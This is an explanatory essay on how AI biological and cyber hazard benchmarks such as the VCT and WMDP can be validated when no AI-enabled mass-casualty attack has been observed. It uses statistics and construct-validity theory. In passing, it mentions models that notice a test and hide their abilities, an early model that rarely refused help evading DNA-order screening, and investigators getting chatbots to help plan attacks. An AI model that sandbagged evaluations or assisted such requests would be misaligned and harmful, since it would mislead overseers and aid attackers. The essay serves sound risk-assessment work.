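# Validating AI hazard proxies without observed real-world attacks

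## What is an AI hazard proxy, and why can it not be checked against attacks?

An AI hazard proxy is a test result that people use as a stand-in for the danger that an AI model would contribute to serious real-world harm, because they cannot measure that danger itself. Most hazard proxies concern biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and many take the form of an exam. Specialists write a few hundred questions about, say, laboratory work with viruses, and a developer compares its model's score with that of human experts. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own. The results influence which safeguards a model gets and who may use it.

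*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. A proxy is useful to the extent that it tracks the thing it replaces. People can eventually check most tests against real outcomes, but nobody can yet check AI hazard tests this way, because there is no publicly known mass-casualty attack in which an AI model's help was decisive.

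### From an imagined attacker to a release

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released GPT-5.6, a family of three models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a public safety report, gives OpenAI's reasoning for the release.

Designing a hazard proxy starts with a threat model, which sets out who might cause a harm, by what steps, and where AI could help. In this case, the attacker is a novice trying to produce a known biological threat, and OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could give such a person meaningful assistance. The next task is to identify a suspected bottleneck, a step at which most would-be attackers fail. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices get stuck on practical laboratory work, especially on troubleshooting (working out why an experiment failed) and tacit knowledge (practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down).

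The test is designed around this bottleneck. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with the Center for AI Safety, and OpenAI runs a set of 350 similar SecureBio questions. Each question describes a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. The best GPT-5.6 model scored 55.5%. OpenAI had set its warning line at 31%, roughly the score of a virologist at the 80th percentile in a sample of 36.

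OpenAI ran three other tests of laboratory skill, and scores on two of them were also above the warning lines, though OpenAI suspects that two of its tests have become too easy to separate strong models. On the third, which involves repairing faulty published protocols, the best model scored 43.5%, below the warning line of 54%. OpenAI concluded that it should treat all three models as High as a precaution, but added that laboratory studies with human participants might change this conclusion.

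OpenAI released the flagship model despite the rating. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model went first to a limited set of trusted organisations, on 26 June. Broad access followed in July, with filters that block dangerous answers, enforcement against suspicious accounts and a separate programme for vetted biology laboratories. In November, OpenAI also released two later models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, with safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both also met the High threshold for biology.

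Six inferences connect the imagined novice to the public release. The table also uses the term "uplift", which means the gain in a person's success or speed from having AI, compared with the same person or group without it.

| Inference | What it assumes in this case | Could data test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model to bottleneck | Novices fail mainly at laboratory troubleshooting | In part, by watching where novices get stuck and studying where past weapons programmes did |
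| Bottleneck to test | Written questions about failed experiments draw on the skill that matters at the bench | Yes, by comparing test scores with laboratory results |
| Score to capability | 55.5% reflects skill in virology, and not leaked answers or exam technique | Yes, with fresh questions, other formats and repeated runs |
| Capability to uplift | A novice with the model gets further than a novice without it | Yes, on harmless substitute tasks |
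| Uplift to danger | More attacks, or deadlier ones, follow | Directly, only with data on attacks |
| Danger to release decision | Safeguards lower the danger enough to justify broad access | In part; how much risk to accept is a value judgement |

Testers have made the most progress in inferring capability from scores. SecureBio built a second version of the VCT that leaves less room for shortcuts. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model scored about 61% on both versions, so shortcuts probably explain little of its result. Some data also supports the release decision. OpenAI reports that its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases in an evaluation set, but that set includes only cases its testers collected or thought to write, and a determined attacker may think of others.

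### The VCT, WMDP and LAB-Bench

Developers use several versions of the VCT. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only the 107 of the full benchmark's 279 questions that do not need images. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses a text-only subset of 101. Percentages from different companies' reports are therefore not strictly comparable. The test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so *Beam Model Technical Report* treats it as a measure of risk-relevant virology knowledge, not the ability to carry out a misuse project from start to finish.

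WMDP is broader and less tied to laboratory work. Its 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions cost more than $200,000 to develop. Li and colleagues began with threat models for each field. Their biology model runs from the idea for an attack, through a cycle of designing, building and testing an agent, to its release. They could not publish questions on the truly dangerous material, so they wrote questions on its precursors, neighbours and components. The questions are therefore a proxy for hazardous knowledge, which is itself a proxy for danger. WMDP was also meant to help researchers remove such knowledge from models.

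FutureHouse, a research organisation, designed LAB-Bench to test whether AI can assist ordinary biologists, and developers use parts of it as hazard proxies. The part most relevant to troubleshooting is ProtocolQA, in which the test makers alter or delete a step in a published protocol, describe the bad result and offer several possible corrections. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, doubt that these planted errors resemble the ones people make, and point out that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. They consider the VCT substantially more informative than either of the other two benchmarks because it targets tacit knowledge relevant to making animal viruses.

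A model's score can depend as much on how a test poses its tasks as on what the tasks are about. *LABBench2* (2026), a successor to LAB-Bench, covers the same families of tasks but requires free-form answers and makes the model find or read files first. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model. If moving from multiple choice to a somewhat more realistic written task lowers accuracy that much, a score on either version is weak evidence about what happens at a laboratory bench.

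### Capability, help and attacks

Public argument about these tests often fails to separate three claims: that a model has a capability, that the capability helps a person, and that the help makes attacks more frequent or severe. For example, AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that only a few hundred people from top virology programmes have had the relevant skills, that language models could give those skills to hundreds of millions, and that the probability of a deliberate release therefore "grows by orders of magnitude". The VCT supports the premise that models can answer hard virology questions, but it provides no evidence on whether hundreds of millions of users could act on the answers or how many of them would want to.

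The first two claims differ in practice because a novice may not know what to ask, or may contaminate a sample while following good advice. When OpenAI assessed an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, in July 2025, it asked seven experts to spend a few hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. The experts expected the largest gains for graduate students and for researchers with some laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to the product on the basis of the first claim and caution about the second, while stating that it lacked "definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice".

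Even a precise measurement of uplift would not settle the third claim. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is the number of serious attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are ten attempts a year and that AI makes success ten times as likely. If the chance rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, the expected rate is one attack in 10,000 years. If it rises from 1% to 10%, the expected rate is one attack every year. A trial result of "tenfold uplift" alone would be consistent with both cases. AI might also increase the number of attempts by encouraging people who would otherwise have given up, and no test of a model can measure that.

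Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps for building a weapon. Ho and Berg say the same of biological benchmarks in general. However, a low score is reassuring only if the testers got the model's best performance out of it. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* lists several reasons why a score may understate capability, including missing tools, weak prompting and models that notice a test and hide what they can do.

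### What an ordinary validation would need

Test makers normally settle such doubts by comparing scores with later outcomes. A university, for example, records each applicant's test score, admits some of the applicants and collects their grades a year later. The grades are the criterion, the outcome that the test should predict. The university then calculates how closely scores and grades move together, usually as a correlation coefficient, *r*. This is the covariance of scores and grades divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it runs from −1 to 1. A high value is evidence of predictive validity, the degree to which test scores forecast the criterion. The check is imperfect because the university never learns what grades the rejected applicants would have earned, but a useless test would normally produce an *r* near zero.

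For AI hazard proxies, the criterion is an unauthorised attack with mass casualties in which AI made a causal difference. "Unauthorised" excludes armed forces acting on a government's orders. Military use of AI may kill many people, but the tests described here concern what a model adds to the abilities of people who misuse it, so war deaths would not show whether the tests are accurate. "Attack" excludes laboratory accidents. "Mass casualties" excludes some harms that developers take seriously. OpenAI, for instance, counts a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking among its catastrophic cyber scenarios, though such a theft might injure nobody.

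The causal condition is the hardest to apply. It is met only if, without the AI, the attack would have failed, never started or done less harm. Having once asked a chatbot about viruses is not enough. SecureBio expects the first offenders to be people who were already almost capable and got a little extra help. In such cases, investigators would find it hardest to prove that the AI made a difference. SecureBio compares this task with the inquiries into the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States and into Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both inquiries took years, even though investigators did not have to determine what software had contributed.

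The same calculation cannot be done with models in place of applicants and attacks in place of grades. No model has a recorded attack, so the standard deviation of the outcomes is zero and the formula for *r* divides by zero. The correlation is therefore undefined rather than low. A single attack would make *r* calculable, but the result would be uninformative because it would depend almost entirely on which model the attacker used. VCT scores have also risen with release dates since 2023, so they would correlate with anything else that has grown over the same years, including the number of people who use AI.

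Hazard scores are also hard to match to outcomes because new models come out so often. OpenAI dated its GPT-5.6 report 9 July 2026 and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) 3 September, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. A student's admissions score still describes the same student a year later, but somebody who worked on a weapon for a year would probably use several models, and no single score would correspond to the result.

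Safeguards change the outcome that the score should predict. SecureBio excludes refusals from its VCT scores, so they do not measure how much help ordinary users get. Testing can also change the model being tested. According to SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, an early version with the company's outer filters switched off refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading DNA-order screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, and the updated version refused all of them. If high scores lead to strong safeguards and the safeguards work, the most capable models may cause no attacks. An analyst who compared scores with attacks would then wrongly conclude that the test had predicted nothing.

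A decisive experiment to fill this gap would give unprotected models to a random half of the people who want to commit mass murder, which nobody would be allowed to do. The blog Planned Obsolescence has described what a permissible version might look like. Non-experts would each get $50,000, a secure laboratory fitted out like a garage and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor, and the other half would have only the internet. Using a defective virus could keep the participants safe, and a trusted team working with law enforcement could take over the most dangerous steps. Such a trial would provide strong evidence about uplift, but its participants, unlike real attackers, would be paid volunteers with a legal laboratory and no wish to hurt anyone.

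Researchers therefore check proxies against substitute criteria, which are other outcomes that can be observed. The main candidates are success in laboratory trials, the record of past weapons programmes, misuse telemetry (what AI providers learn about attempted misuse from accounts, flagged requests and investigations) and cyberattacks, which do occur. Where no outcome exists, expert forecasts can provide an estimate. Some evidence about a test, such as whether specialists outscore novices on it, requires no attack data.

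## What does the absence of AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks show?

As of December 2026, the evidence that no AI-enabled mass-casualty attack has occurred is mostly indirect. People whose job is to watch for such an attack still discuss it as something that might happen. In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could "change the stakes" on bioweapons (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, 2026). He was more definite about lesser uses, speaking of "terrorists seeking to exploit AI to improve reconnaissance and attack methodologies" (Adler, *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*, 2026). In the same month *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, made nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical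 terrorist attack may occur.

Generative AI has been linked to smaller attacks. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026) reports that law enforcement described the Las Vegas Cybertruck bombing of January 2025 as the first known use of ChatGPT to build an explosive device, and that a Canadian school shooter allegedly consulted ChatGPT before a deadly attack in February 2026. *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), counts at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. Consulting a chatbot does not by itself meet the causal condition, but the count of zero depends on how one defines "mass-casualty" and "because of".

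### The arithmetic of zero events

Suppose that attacks of a given kind occur independently of one another at an average rate of λ a year. The Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, gives the probability of seeing none in *T* years:

P(no attacks) = exp(−λ*T*)

If attacks happened at an average rate of one a year, the probability of three years without one would be exp(−3), or about 5%, where exp(*x*) means the constant *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. Anyone who expected that rate three years ago now has good reason to doubt it.

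The same formula gives an upper bound on the rate. Setting the probability of no attacks to 5% and solving for λ gives 2.996/*T*, which statisticians round to 3/*T* and call the "rule of three". After three years without an attack the bound is one attack a year, and after ten it would be 0.3 a year. If the true rate were above the bound, there would be less than a 5% chance of going that long without an attack. The bound is not an estimate of the true rate, which could be far lower.

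| Assumed rate | Chance of three quiet years | Quiet years needed before the bound excludes this rate |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 5% | 3 |
| One in 5 years | 55% | 15 |
| One in 20 years | 86% | 60 |
| 1.5% a year | 96% | 200 |
| 0.3% a year | 99% | 1,000 |

The last two rows matter most in the current debate. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached a certain level of skill in virology. Three years without such an epidemic have a probability of 0.997³, or 99.1%, if the risk is 0.3% a year, and of 0.985³, or 95.6%, if it is 1.5%. The likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, measures how strongly the quiet years favour the lower figure. It is about 1.04. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely would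 move from 50% to 50.9% in favour of the lower one.

Ratios from separate years multiply, and each quiet year contributes a factor of 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012. Reaching a factor of ten, which many people would consider solid evidence, would therefore take about 190 quiet years.

Older forecasts about all bioweapons, with or without AI, lead to a similar result. The institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 with 80 experts, 14 of them specialists in biological risk, and 89 "superforecasters", people with strong records on short-range questions. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* how many bioweapon attacks with at least 1,000 deaths each group expected by 2050. The biology experts' median forecasts for states and non-state groups add up to 3.4, and the superforecasters' to 2. Spread evenly over 28 years, these are rates of about 0.12 and 0.07 attacks a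 year. There has been no such attack in the four years since, which had a probability of 62% at the experts' rate and 75% at the superforecasters'. The second probability is about 1.2 times the first, which slightly favours the superforecasters but is far too small a difference to show that they were right.

The absence of attacks also cannot produce a risk estimate on its own. Someone who initially considered every yearly probability from 0 to 100% equally likely would, after three years without an attack, estimate a 20% chance of one in the next year, by Laplace's rule of succession, (0 + 1)/(3 + 2). Someone who started with a firm belief in 0.3% would stay very close to 0.3%. These estimates differ almost entirely because of the starting assumptions. The tournament's participants faced this problem even without AI. Most of them counted only actual attacks that would have met the question's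 terms, which gave them a historical rate of zero for most bioweapon questions, and they disagreed about whether to also count attempted or suspected attacks.

The absence of mass-casualty attacks also does not show why none occurred. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) splits the danger of catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity of the result. A year without mass-casualty attacks is equally consistent with few attempts or with many failures. Better technical advice could matter much more if many people are trying and failing than if hardly anyone is trying.

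### Why three quiet years may count for less than three

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the early models were weak by the standards of current hazard tests. *How to solve AI biosecurity* dates the change in developers' own judgements of the risk to spring 2025. In April, OpenAI concluded that its models were approaching its high-risk level for biology. In May, Anthropic published trials in which its Claude Opus 4 model improved people's performance on tasks related to acquiring bioweapons by a factor of 2.53, and it activated stricter safeguards. If the count starts there, the relevant period without attacks is about a year and a half. Over that period, even an average rate of one attack a year would leave a 22% chance of seeing none, and the rule of three would exclude only rates above two a year.

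The formula also assumes a constant rate. If the rate changes, the exponent becomes the rate added up over the whole period, and a past without attacks gives less assurance about the future. If the rate doubles every year, the next year carries more expected attacks than all previous years combined. Real rates can jump faster than that. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* gives the example of cartel drone attacks in Mexico, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022. A forecast for 2021 based on the 2020 rate would have been too low by a factor of about 20. Human skill drove that rise, not AI, so the case shows only that violent groups can adopt a technology abruptly. SecureBio notes that use of AI coding agents took off as soon as they were good enough for ordinary software work, and that nobody knows in advance where a similar threshold might lie in biology.

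An attacker also needs time to prepare: to choose a method, obtain materials and work through a few failures. If that takes a year, a plot that began in May 2025 could not have produced an attack before May 2026, and only about the last half-year of the record is evidence about what the models of 2025 made possible. If attacks occurred at an average rate of one a year, the chance of seeing none in half a year would be 61%.

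Safeguards may also have stopped some attacks. If so, the absence of attacks is reassuring about models as released, but it is almost no evidence of how dangerous the same models would be without safeguards.

Safeguards may not fully explain the absence of AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. ICCT cites a test by Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, in which a third of the 27 models tested gave answers the testers considered helpful to terrorists. These results mostly concern conventional terrorism, but developers have put much of their safeguard effort into biology. Anthropic's most recent models, for example, launched with specific restrictions on biological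 research queries. Safeguards may therefore explain more of the absence of AI-enabled biological attacks than of AI-enabled bombings.

### Looking in the right place

The absence of an event is informative to the extent that someone looked where it would have appeared. Panjabi (2026) gives an example in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*. In 2023, H5N1 influenza infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi's team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would signal an emergency. The team and health officials compared data from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years and found no unusual rise, so Panjabi advised waiting. The lack of a rise was evidence against sustained spread because an outbreak would have sent patients to those emergency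 rooms.

Outsiders cannot make a similar check for AI-assisted plots. According to *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* (Zimmermann, 2026), Anthropic said in September 2026 that no company had yet publicly shared evidence of potential misuse of its platform to develop biological weapons. Anthropic then disclosed five potential cases it had found between December and August. An outsider counting public cases in the summer of 2026 would have found none because companies had not published any.

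The five cases do not show that an attack was close. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that they are not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". Anthropic took them instead as evidence of substantial dual-use research (work with both peaceful and harmful applications) by people linked to hostile states, who "routinely evade our access controls". It added that intent is hard to determine when sophisticated users can hide their motives. Police and intelligence services may also have kept foiled plots secret. The public record is therefore a poor guide to how many people have attempted an attack, but a much better guide to how many have succeeded, because governments would struggle to conceal an attack that killed many people.

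Even so, people might not recognise such an attack as AI-enabled, or might take a long time to do so. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) uses ten incidents to test its proposed rules for alerting governments. One is a near-miss with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, in which investigators had not confirmed that AI played any part and the accused already knew some toxicology. This resembles the case SecureBio expects, in which the first offender is already almost capable of an attack without AI, so AI's contribution would be hard to prove. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls on the United States to invest in microbial forensics, which uses laboratory evidence to trace a pathogen's origin. Better forensics could help to show that an outbreak was deliberate, but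 would not show what a chatbot had contributed.

The 2022 tournament offers a way to count such cases. When a pathogen kills at least 1,000 people and its origin is in doubt, a panel of experts estimates the probability that it escaped from a laboratory, and a 30% probability counts as 0.3 of an event. Analysts could do the same when AI's contribution to an attack is disputed, rather than counting the case as zero or one.

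Doubts about AI's role can hide an AI-enabled attack only among attacks that people know about. Few of those used biological or chemical weapons. In September 2026, Breaking Defense still cited the 1995 Tokyo subway attack and the anthrax letters as its examples. It reported that conventional terrorism kills thousands of people every year. Those attacks are much more numerous, so a contribution from AI could easily go unnoticed among them.

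The formula can include both safeguards and missed attributions. Let *q* be the share of would-be attacks that get past safeguards and that investigators then recognise as AI-enabled. The probability of an empty public record becomes exp(−*q*λ*T*). If safeguards stop half of the attacks and investigators recognise half of the rest, *q* is one quarter. With these invented shares and an underlying rate of one would-be attack a year, the chance of three years without a recorded attack rises from 5% to 47%. If the period starts in mid-2025, the chance is 69%.

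### Attacks that leave no observers

A further objection is that people can only look back on a history they survived. An attack that killed everyone would leave no one to count it, so any analyst would see a record without human extinction, however high the risk had been. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when an outcome affects whether anyone is there to record it. Writers on existential risk call the resulting blind spot an "anthropic shadow".

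The size of the effect depends on how many people an attack kills. Let *p* be the Poisson probability of no attack, and let *s* be an analyst's chance of surviving one. Ignoring the possibility of several attacks, the probability that a surviving analyst sees an empty record is *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*s*). For extinction, *s* is zero and this probability is 1 whatever the attack rate, so an empty record is not evidence for a low rate over a high one. For an attack that kills 10% of humanity, *s* is 0.9, and a *p* of 60% gives a probability of 62.5%. For one that kills 100,000 people out of eight billion, *s* is about 0.99999 and the correction is negligible.

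Philosophers disagree even about whether human survival is evidence that extinction risk is low. One argument is that analysts should count their own survival as evidence, since it was more likely if the risk was low. This dispute matters for estimates of extinction risk but has almost no bearing on the attacks that most hazard proxies concern. Short exposure, safeguards and poor detection are much better reasons to be cautious about interpreting the years without observed attacks.

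### Which predictions the quiet years count against

Sceptics can point out that terrorists have had access to chatbots for four years and have mostly used them for ordinary tasks. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, a May 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, finds limited evidence that these tools significantly improve operational capability, and argues that many of the feared uses "remain hypothetical". It attributes this to terrorists' preference for cheap, reliable tools that are easy to adapt. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA set off bombs with the Memopark, a Swiss pocket timer that reminded drivers when their parking was about to expire. Al-Qaeda, by contrast, invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological research in the 1990s and early 2000s and has yet to demonstrate a serious operational capability.

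The number of AI users strengthens the sceptics' case. If 500 million people had access to a model that made a mass-casualty attack easy, and one in 50 million of them carried one out each year, there would be ten attacks a year on average, and the chance of a year with none would be about 1 in 22,000. Safeguards and detection problems could not plausibly explain why no attacks had been observed at that rate. So either the models do not make such attacks easy, or far fewer people want to commit them, or both.

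However, few of the people who worry about AI and bioweapons hold such a view. The higher of the two expert estimates puts the risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people at 1.5% a year. At that rate, three years without one were 96% likely, so their absence should not surprise an expert who accepts the estimate. The gap between the estimates still matters for policy, because a risk of 0.3% a year means at least 300 expected deaths annually, while 1.5% means at least 1,500. The years without an attack are strong evidence against frequent attacks, but almost no evidence on whether AI has raised a small risk fivefold.

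How much trouble a past prediction is in depends on its wording:

- In 2023 Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, said that "AI-enabled attacks are probably round the corner", as Harrison Dupré, in *UK Appointee Warns Rogue AIs Could Recruit Terrorists*, reports. If he had meant mass-casualty attacks at about one a year, the three and a half quiet years since would have had a probability of only 3%. But he named no scale, and people have since used chatbots in smaller plots, so his words have held up reasonably well.
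- In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. This was a forecast about what people would be able to do, and the absence of attacks barely tests it.
- AI Frontiers argued that the spread of virology skills through AI makes the probability of a deliberate release grow "by orders of magnitude". Starting from 0.3% a year, a tenfold rise would leave a 96% chance of no attack since mid-2025, a hundredfold rise 64%, and a thousandfold rise 1%. Only the last version is in serious trouble.
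- A review that the West Point article quotes says it is "a matter of when, not if" terrorist organisations will weaponise a broad range of AI applications. With no date attached, no quiet period of any length could count against it.

Panjabi rejects both usual reactions to the present record, that AI has made bioweapons "frighteningly accessible" and that the safeguards worked. He proposes watching for three earlier signs. The first is evidence that someone without advanced training used AI to get past experimental problems that used to require expert judgement. The second is an order to a DNA supplier for a dangerous AI-generated sequence. The third is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires.

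This approach would provide evidence sooner, because it uses events that are more common than attacks. Suppose there were a hundred serious, detectable laboratory attempts for every successful attack, and the same fivefold difference applied to them. The competing rates would then be 0.3 and 1.5 attempts a year, instead of a 0.3% and 1.5% annual chance of an attack. Reaching a likelihood ratio of ten would take a little under two years without a detected attempt, instead of 190 years without an attack.

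## Can a hazard benchmark be validated with no outcome to predict?

Psychologists had to validate tests without a definitive outcome to predict long before anyone tested AI models for hazards. No single outcome defines anxiety or creativity, for example. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed a way to validate such tests. They called the attribute a test is meant to measure a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of that construct, and they argued that psychologists must investigate it whenever no criterion is "entirely adequate to define the quality to be measured".

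### A network of predictions

The method starts with a theory of how the construct relates to other things. Cronbach and Meehl called these expected relations a nomological network, or network of laws. Some of the laws must involve something observable, because otherwise no result could count against the theory. Researchers then check the theory's predictions.

In their example, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. Further studies find that it correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The whole pattern supports anxiety rather than ambition, although no single result serves as the criterion.

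For SecureBio's virology test, the VCT, the construct might be skill at troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. A network around it could include these predictions:

- Models that do well on the VCT also do well on troubleshooting questions in other formats.
- If a developer leaves virology papers out of the training data, VCT scores fall while general reasoning scores hardly change.
- Virologists outscore people who have never worked in a laboratory.
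- People rescue more failed experiments with advice from a high-scoring model than from a low-scoring one.

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "rationalization is not construct validation", so a test maker who explains away each failed prediction has not validated the test. They also required the people who use a test to accept roughly the same network of laws linking the construct to observations, and hazard testing often lacks that agreement. Someone who thinks novices fail because of poor manual skill will not accept written troubleshooting questions as a measure of hazard, even if the scores correlate well with scores on similar tests.

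Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have used such networks to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### From a VCT score to a decision

Later theorists turned this idea into checklists. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson et al., 2026) summarises two influential ones. Samuel Messick treated construct validity as a single concept with six aspects, which apply to the VCT roughly as follows.

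| Aspect | Question | Position for the VCT |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the questions sample the relevant work? | In part: they cover troubleshooting but leave out explicitly hazardous material |
| Substantive | Do models answer by using the skill in question? | Probably: the writers avoided answers that a web search would find, and a version with fewer shortcuts gave GPT-6.2 Astra a similar score |
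| Structural | Does the marking suit the skill? | Debatable: one wrong choice among up to ten statements loses all the credit |
| Generalisability | Would other questions, wordings or runs give similar scores? | Cheap to check |
| External | Do scores relate to other measures as the theory predicts? | Known for some written tests, much less for practical work |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the scores? | High scores lead to safeguards, but developers might also train models towards the test |

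Messick also named two main threats to validity. A test may cover too little of the construct (under-representation), or its scores may partly reflect something else (construct-irrelevant variance). The VCT is exposed to the first because it cannot test manual skill, and to the second because some questions require a model to read images. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which introduces a biosecurity benchmark for AI agents, recommends choosing tasks that match the steps of a pathway to harm. This would reduce under-representation, but only for steps that a computer can carry out.

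Michael Kane's account is more useful for finding the weakest point. He described validation as an argument with four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. All four apply to OpenAI's result for GPT-5.6, which scored 55.5% on 350 VCT-style questions.

The answer key is one source of doubt about a model's score. Ho and Berg note that VCT questions are so specialised that they approach the limits of expert consensus. The marking rule, which gives credit only when a model judges every statement in a question correctly, can also turn a small improvement in judgement into a large jump in the score. If every question has seven statements and a model judges each one correctly 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would earn credit on 0.92⁷, or 56%, of the questions. At 95% per statement, it would earn credit on 70%.

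Generalisation is the inference from the score on these questions to the score on all similar questions. If the 350 questions were a random sample, the 95% margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, and about 10 points for the 101-question version that some developers use. Both margins are well below the 24.5-point gap between GPT-5.6's score and OpenAI's warning line. However, the calculation leaves out error from how the questions are worded. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that benchmark writers usually give each question a single wording, although models are sensitive to rephrasing. Testers can measure this error by rewording the questions.

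Extrapolation, the inference from the score to performance in the real domain, is the weakest part of the argument. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns that accuracy on written or computer-simulated tasks may not predict performance through a whole laboratory project. Human exams have a similar problem, but the person who takes a driving theory test later does the driving, whereas a language model that passes the VCT can only help someone else do the laboratory work.

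Intermediate evidence helps less than one might expect. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, suggests multiplying the share of validity that survives each stage of an evaluation, so that stages retaining 70%, 80% and 75% together retain at most 42%. Caban offers this as a heuristic. With correlations the position can be worse. If a test correlates at *r*₁ with success in a laboratory trial, and success in the trial correlates at *r*₂ with success in real attacks, the correlation between the test and real attacks can lie anywhere in the range

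*r*₁*r*₂ ± √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²))

If the test's correlation with the trial and the trial's correlation with attacks are both 0.7, which most psychologists would consider strong, the correlation between the test and attacks could be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. It could be that low because the test and the attacks might depend on different parts of what the trial measures. If both correlations are 0.8, the range is 0.28 to 1, so the test is guaranteed to predict attacks well only when both correlations are very strong.

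The decision step goes from the estimate of real performance to an action. A developer can rely less on the earlier steps by making a comparative claim. *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes that Beam adds an "immaterial" amount to biological-weapons capability relative to models whose weights anyone can download. To accept this, a reader needs to know only that Beam is no more dangerous relative to those models than its scores suggest, not how much danger a given score represents. The weakness of comparative claims is that the baseline moves, so many small increases, each immaterial relative to the last, could add up to a large one.

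### Two reviews of existing evaluations

In June 2025 Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI, reviewed what eight developers had reported about biological evaluations of their latest models. Anthropic reported ten for Claude Opus 4, Google DeepMind five for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI four for o3 and o4-mini. Meta mentioned testing but gave almost no details. Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These counts are eighteen months old, and some developers have since published much more.

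Many of the other evaluations were too opaque to interpret. In Anthropic's trial of planning to acquire a bioweapon, for example, the threshold for significant additional risk was five times the score of participants who had only the internet. Those participants scored 25%, which would put the threshold at 125%. That makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%. Anthropic had published neither the range of scores nor the marking scheme, so outsiders could not check even the scoring step in Kane's framework.

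Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but did make the risk plausible enough to justify Anthropic's precautions. The largest gaps concerned physical work, as the evaluations barely tested manual skill or access to a well-equipped laboratory, the two obstacles that sceptics emphasise. Ho and Berg thought sceptics might overstate the importance of manual skill, since virologists do not usually single it out as the main barrier and some tacit knowledge is not manual.

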